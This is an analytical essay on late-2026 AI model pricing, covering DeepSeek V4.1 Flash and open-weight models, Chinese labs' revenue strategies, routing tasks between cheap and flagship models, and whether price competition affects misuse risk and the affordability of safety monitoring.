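The cheapest strong rival of the autumn was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one, according to DeepSeek (2026). Its cache uses a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices, which double at peak hours. The last column shows the cost of an agent session with 100,000 fresh input tokens, 3.5 million cached ones and 100,000 output tokens, close to the mix that Smékal recorded.

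| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.086 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.171 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.095 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $3.10 |

OpenAI's smallest model costs about as much per token as DeepSeek's, so a Chinese open-weight model is no longer automatically the cheap option. However, per-token prices make wordy models look cheaper than they are, because those models use more tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the October version a score of 45 at $0.26 a task and reports that it writes much more text than comparable models. On the same generation of that index, Opus 5.5 had led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra had cost $3.26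 a task.

DeepSeek was confident enough in the smaller V4.1 Flash to phase out its flagship, V4 Pro. Since 14 September it has sent all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, at the lower price, and will do so until a new Pro model is ready.

The best open-weight models are not especially cheap. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best one on 1 September scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 30% as much. That is about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Three weeks later OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol for $2 and $10. Size is a likely cause of the open models' price, since a model as large as Kimi K3 needs many linked chips no matter who hosts it.

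Chinese developers' models are still cheaper on average. The research firm Rhodium Group found in September that leading Chinese models mostly cost $0.04 to $0.50 for a standard task, compared with $2 to $4 for the strongest Claude model, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). That was after a round of price rises in China.

Competition from these models may explain part of the American price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% three days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Reveal Cheaper AI Models* (Turner, 2026) gives the same explanation for the September releases. OpenAI attributes its cuts to cheaper serving. Both explanations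 could be true, because lower costs let a lab cut prices and competition gives it a reason to. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3-Flash in August at $0.15 and $0.50, and within a month OpenAI had priced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

### How Chinese developers make money

In a report for Epoch AI, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. The six leading Chinese developers together earned about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies combined: ByteDance $4.0 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek $1.0 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. Using the $50 billion that OpenAI reported for the autumn hardly changes the ratio.

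Publishing a model's weights spreads it quickly, but the lab loses the power to set its price. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* describes how this happened to Z.ai, which put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August at a promotional half price and published the weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew 17% over the same period, so Z.ai's volume fell by about 70% (0.22 × 1.17 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.29).

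DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 providers selling V4.1 Flash on 8 October. Relace had the lowest input price, $0.018, about an eighth of DeepSeek's off-peak price, but it charged $1.00 for output and $0.01 for cached input. The agent session above would therefore cost $0.137 on Relace, compared with $0.086 on DeepSeek and $0.080 on Morph, another host. DeepSeek can still match most of its competitors' prices on long agent sessions because it charges so little for cached input.

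Efficient serving also protects the profit of a developer that releases open weights. Epoch AI's report puts the gross margin on DeepSeek's V4 models at 70 to 80%, against 24.6% for Z.ai's token sales in the first half of 2026. A developer with open weights can therefore earn a good margin on each token it serves, even if other companies serve most of its model's tokens.

Chinese developers have tried several ways around this problem:

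- **Consumer apps** have huge audiences and few paying users. About 6% of users paid for MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025, and the gross margin was 4.7%.
- **Custom systems for companies and governments** earned Z.ai a margin of 48.8% in 2025, but each one needs its own installation and upkeep. Z.ai cut their share of its revenue from 73.7% to 13.5%.
- **Licence fees** are new. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. Courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in model weights, and the licence exempts companies that use the model internally.
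- **Sales of something else** suit the big firms. Alibaba's cloud and computing revenue grew 45% to $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance sells advertising to makers of short dramas, who now produce most of them with AI.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba and Z.ai each kept new models closed in the spring of 2026 because they needed the revenue. If more developers do the same, the supply of strong open-weight models could shrink, which would reduce the pressure on American labs' prices.

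### Who keeps the profits

Accounts differ on who will benefit financially. In one, the lab with the most capable models keeps the hard, profitable work. In another, models become interchangeable and buyers keep the gains as lower prices. In a third, the advantage moves to companies with computing power, distribution and products.

A lab's lead in capability is worth most on valuable work, and its worth depends on the gap in success rates, not on the leader's score alone. Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to a buyer, and an open-weight model completes it 80% of the time at $1 an attempt, while a closed model completes it 90% of the time. With one attempt, the open-weight model is worth $79 to the buyer after its cost, so the closed lab can charge up to $11. If the open-weight model improves to 88%, that limit falls to $3, however little the closed model costs to serve. If the job is worth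 $1,000, the two limits are $101 and $21.

The premium seems to go to the lab that is best at particular valuable work, and general benchmarks identify that lab poorly. Two labs at the frontier earn ten times as much as six followers, which seems to support the idea that the lab with the leading model keeps the hard work. But Anthropic earned most of that money while it was not first on the ECI. Before Fable 5 in June 2026, its last model to lead the index was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two years earlier. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks, yet they say most experts date the start of useful agents to Opus 4.5, because it was more reliable within Anthropic's coding product. They also prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

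Token shares can hide this premium. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts Anthropic at 15.4% of the tokens on OpenRouter, behind the Chinese companies Xiaomi and DeepSeek. If Anthropic's tokens cost ten times as much on average as everyone else's, its share of spending there would be about 65%.

**Models become interchangeable.** Z.ai's loss of 66 points of market share in 20 days is what we would expect if models were interchangeable, but every host in that market was selling the same weights. Different models are weaker substitutes for each other than copies of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that buyers on OpenRouter switch readily, but mainly to get better models, not lower prices. The high gross margins in the same study suggest that labs were still keeping much of the benefit of falling costs, at least before the September price cuts took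 effect.

Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading labs less than they appear to, because the labs' own models also get cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Prices in late 2026 support this for customers. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for $0.72 a task, so a buyer of V4.1 Flash could get close to the flagship's performance from a closed model for $0.46 more per task.

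The reply is weaker on profits. A lab that matches a cheap rival's price keeps its customers but may earn less from them. Part of the price drop in Tabarrok's example, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, probably came from OpenAI's 80% price cut, which competition may have forced. Open-weight models are also getting cheaper quickly. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell almost as fast among the best-value open-weight models as among the best-value models overall. Tabarrok is probably right that open models won't leave the leaders without customers, but they can limit what the leaders charge for ordinary work.

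Compute, distribution and products decide the competition between labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20% of the American level. Labs use compute to run experiments as well as to serve customers, so a lab with ten times as much can make many more mistakes on the way to a better model.

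Distribution also helps labs compete. ByteDance and Alibaba, the two Chinese firms with the most AI revenue, already had clouds, apps and advertisers. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects expects closed labs to gain further by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs on other companies' servers does not see that feedback.

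Yet neither compute nor distribution has been enough alone. OpenAI has far more consumers than Anthropic but earns less. Google owns its chips, its cloud and the world's main search engine, yet Wing reports that Google's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from about 37% to 13% in a year. OpenRouter doesn't count traffic inside Google's own products, so the decline is evidence only about developers. The account best explains which labs can afford to keep competing. The product built around the model has mattered more so far in determining which of them earn the most.

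### How deployment changes

Cheap models let companies send routine tasks to a cheap model and pass only the tasks it can't do to a flagship. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, calls this an "advisor model", according to PixelMind AI's summary of a CNBC report. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving routine tasks to open models that can cost up to 50 times less.

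Let c be the cost of an attempt by the cheap model, F the flagship's cost, v the cost of checking an attempt and r the cheap model's success rate. Trying the cheap model first saves money if:

c + v < r × (F + v)

Trying V4.1 Flash first, at $0.26 a task, and sending its failures to GPT-6 Astra, at $3.26, saves money if checking is free and Flash succeeds on at least 8% of tasks. If checking an answer from either model costs $1, Flash has to succeed on about 30%. Both thresholds are low, so the practical difficulty is catching wrong answers that look right.

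If the cheap model succeeds on 70% of tasks and checking is free, buyers can try every task on it first and send only the failures to the flagship. A hundred tasks then cost $26 on the cheap model and $98 on the flagship, or $124 in total, compared with $326 on the flagship alone. The flagship's maker completes 30% of the tasks and receives 79% of the spending, which fits the idea that the leader keeps the hard work. But its revenue falls by 70%, and it recovers the loss only if buyers find more hard tasks.

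Companies can also run many agents at once. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is roughly 30 to 60 DeepSeek agents for each Fable agent. If each DeepSeek agent had an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 40 would solve it 87% of the time. Somebody would still have to pick out the right answer, and if the problem is beyond the model, all 40 will fail. Running many agents therefore suits work such as searching for bugs, where a test can confirm a success. Epoch AI leaves open whether there will be enough demand for so many agents.

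Businesses have changed their behaviour less than developers have. Ramp found that 6.1% of companies that pay for AI were paying for platforms that host open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). According to PixelMind AI, Chinese open models went from about 1% of traffic on OpenRouter in 2024 to over 60% in May 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so its figures overstate the shift. Ramp's probably understate it, because they miss companies that run open models on their own servers or through a large cloud provider. Fortune (2026) also describes start-ups and Fortune 500 companies quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets. The volume is large even at one hosting company, Fireworks, which processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues say this is twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

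When DeepSeek redirected V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, customers who wanted the old model could move to another host because its weights are public. Customers of a closed model can't do this when the lab retires it. Some companies may choose an open model for that security even when it saves them no money.

### Whether competing on cost is safer

Competition over cost looks safer than competition over capability, because buyers get abilities that labs have already had time to test, and no lab has to train a new and poorly understood model to win. The proposed cap on pretraining loss would push labs toward competing on cost, since they could still make their models more efficient.

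Labs have competed on cost before, but it did not last. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing reasoning models, and in September 2024 o1-preview restarted competition on capability. So without a binding limit, a run of cheap releases is poor evidence that dangerous research has paused. Labs can also use efficiency gains to build more capable models.

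Cheaper models also give more people access to existing abilities, some of them dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, as the price of reaching a given benchmark score does, it would be about $77. The cost of such attacks may not fall that fast, but even a much slower decline would let many more people afford them.

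Defenders benefit from cheap models too. Epoch AI's July newsletter reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Some of these organisations had been using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs before the public could buy a comparable model. That head start ends when rivals catch up. Anthropic's Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Axios notes, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure those cyber abilities, so his estimate could still have been right. But a government that counted on having a year to prepare would be taking a risk.

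A price war between closed labs carries less risk of misuse than the same fall in price through open weights. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-6 Luna, block abusive customers and withdraw the model. Z.ai can do none of this for GLM 5.3 once somebody has downloaded the weights. But a price war between closed labs also puts pressure on open-weight developers to keep up.

Cheap models also make AI research cheaper, which could speed up the capability race that a cost race was supposed to replace. The effect depends on how much of the research budget goes to running agents. If agents account for 30% and experiments for the other 70%, making agents ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 73% of what it was, so the same budget buys about 1.4 times as much research. Methods that also make training cheaper would add to this. A guest essay on Noahpinion mentions a simple METR forecast that AI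 will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but warns that limited compute or diminishing returns could still hold progress to its current rate. According to Stewart, frontier models could not yet automate AI research as of October, based on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests that ability.

Thin margins can also make safety measures harder to afford. Suppose a lab runs a second model to monitor the first, which adds 10% to the serving cost. If the lab sells tokens for $10 that cost $4 to serve, monitoring takes $0.40 of its $6 gross profit, or about 7%. If a price war then cuts the price to $5 and the serving cost stays the same, monitoring takes 40% of the remaining $1. The lab and its rivals would all be tempted to monitor less. Requiring every provider to monitor would remove the advantage of skipping it, but the rule would be very hard to enforce on people who run open-weight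 models on their own hardware.
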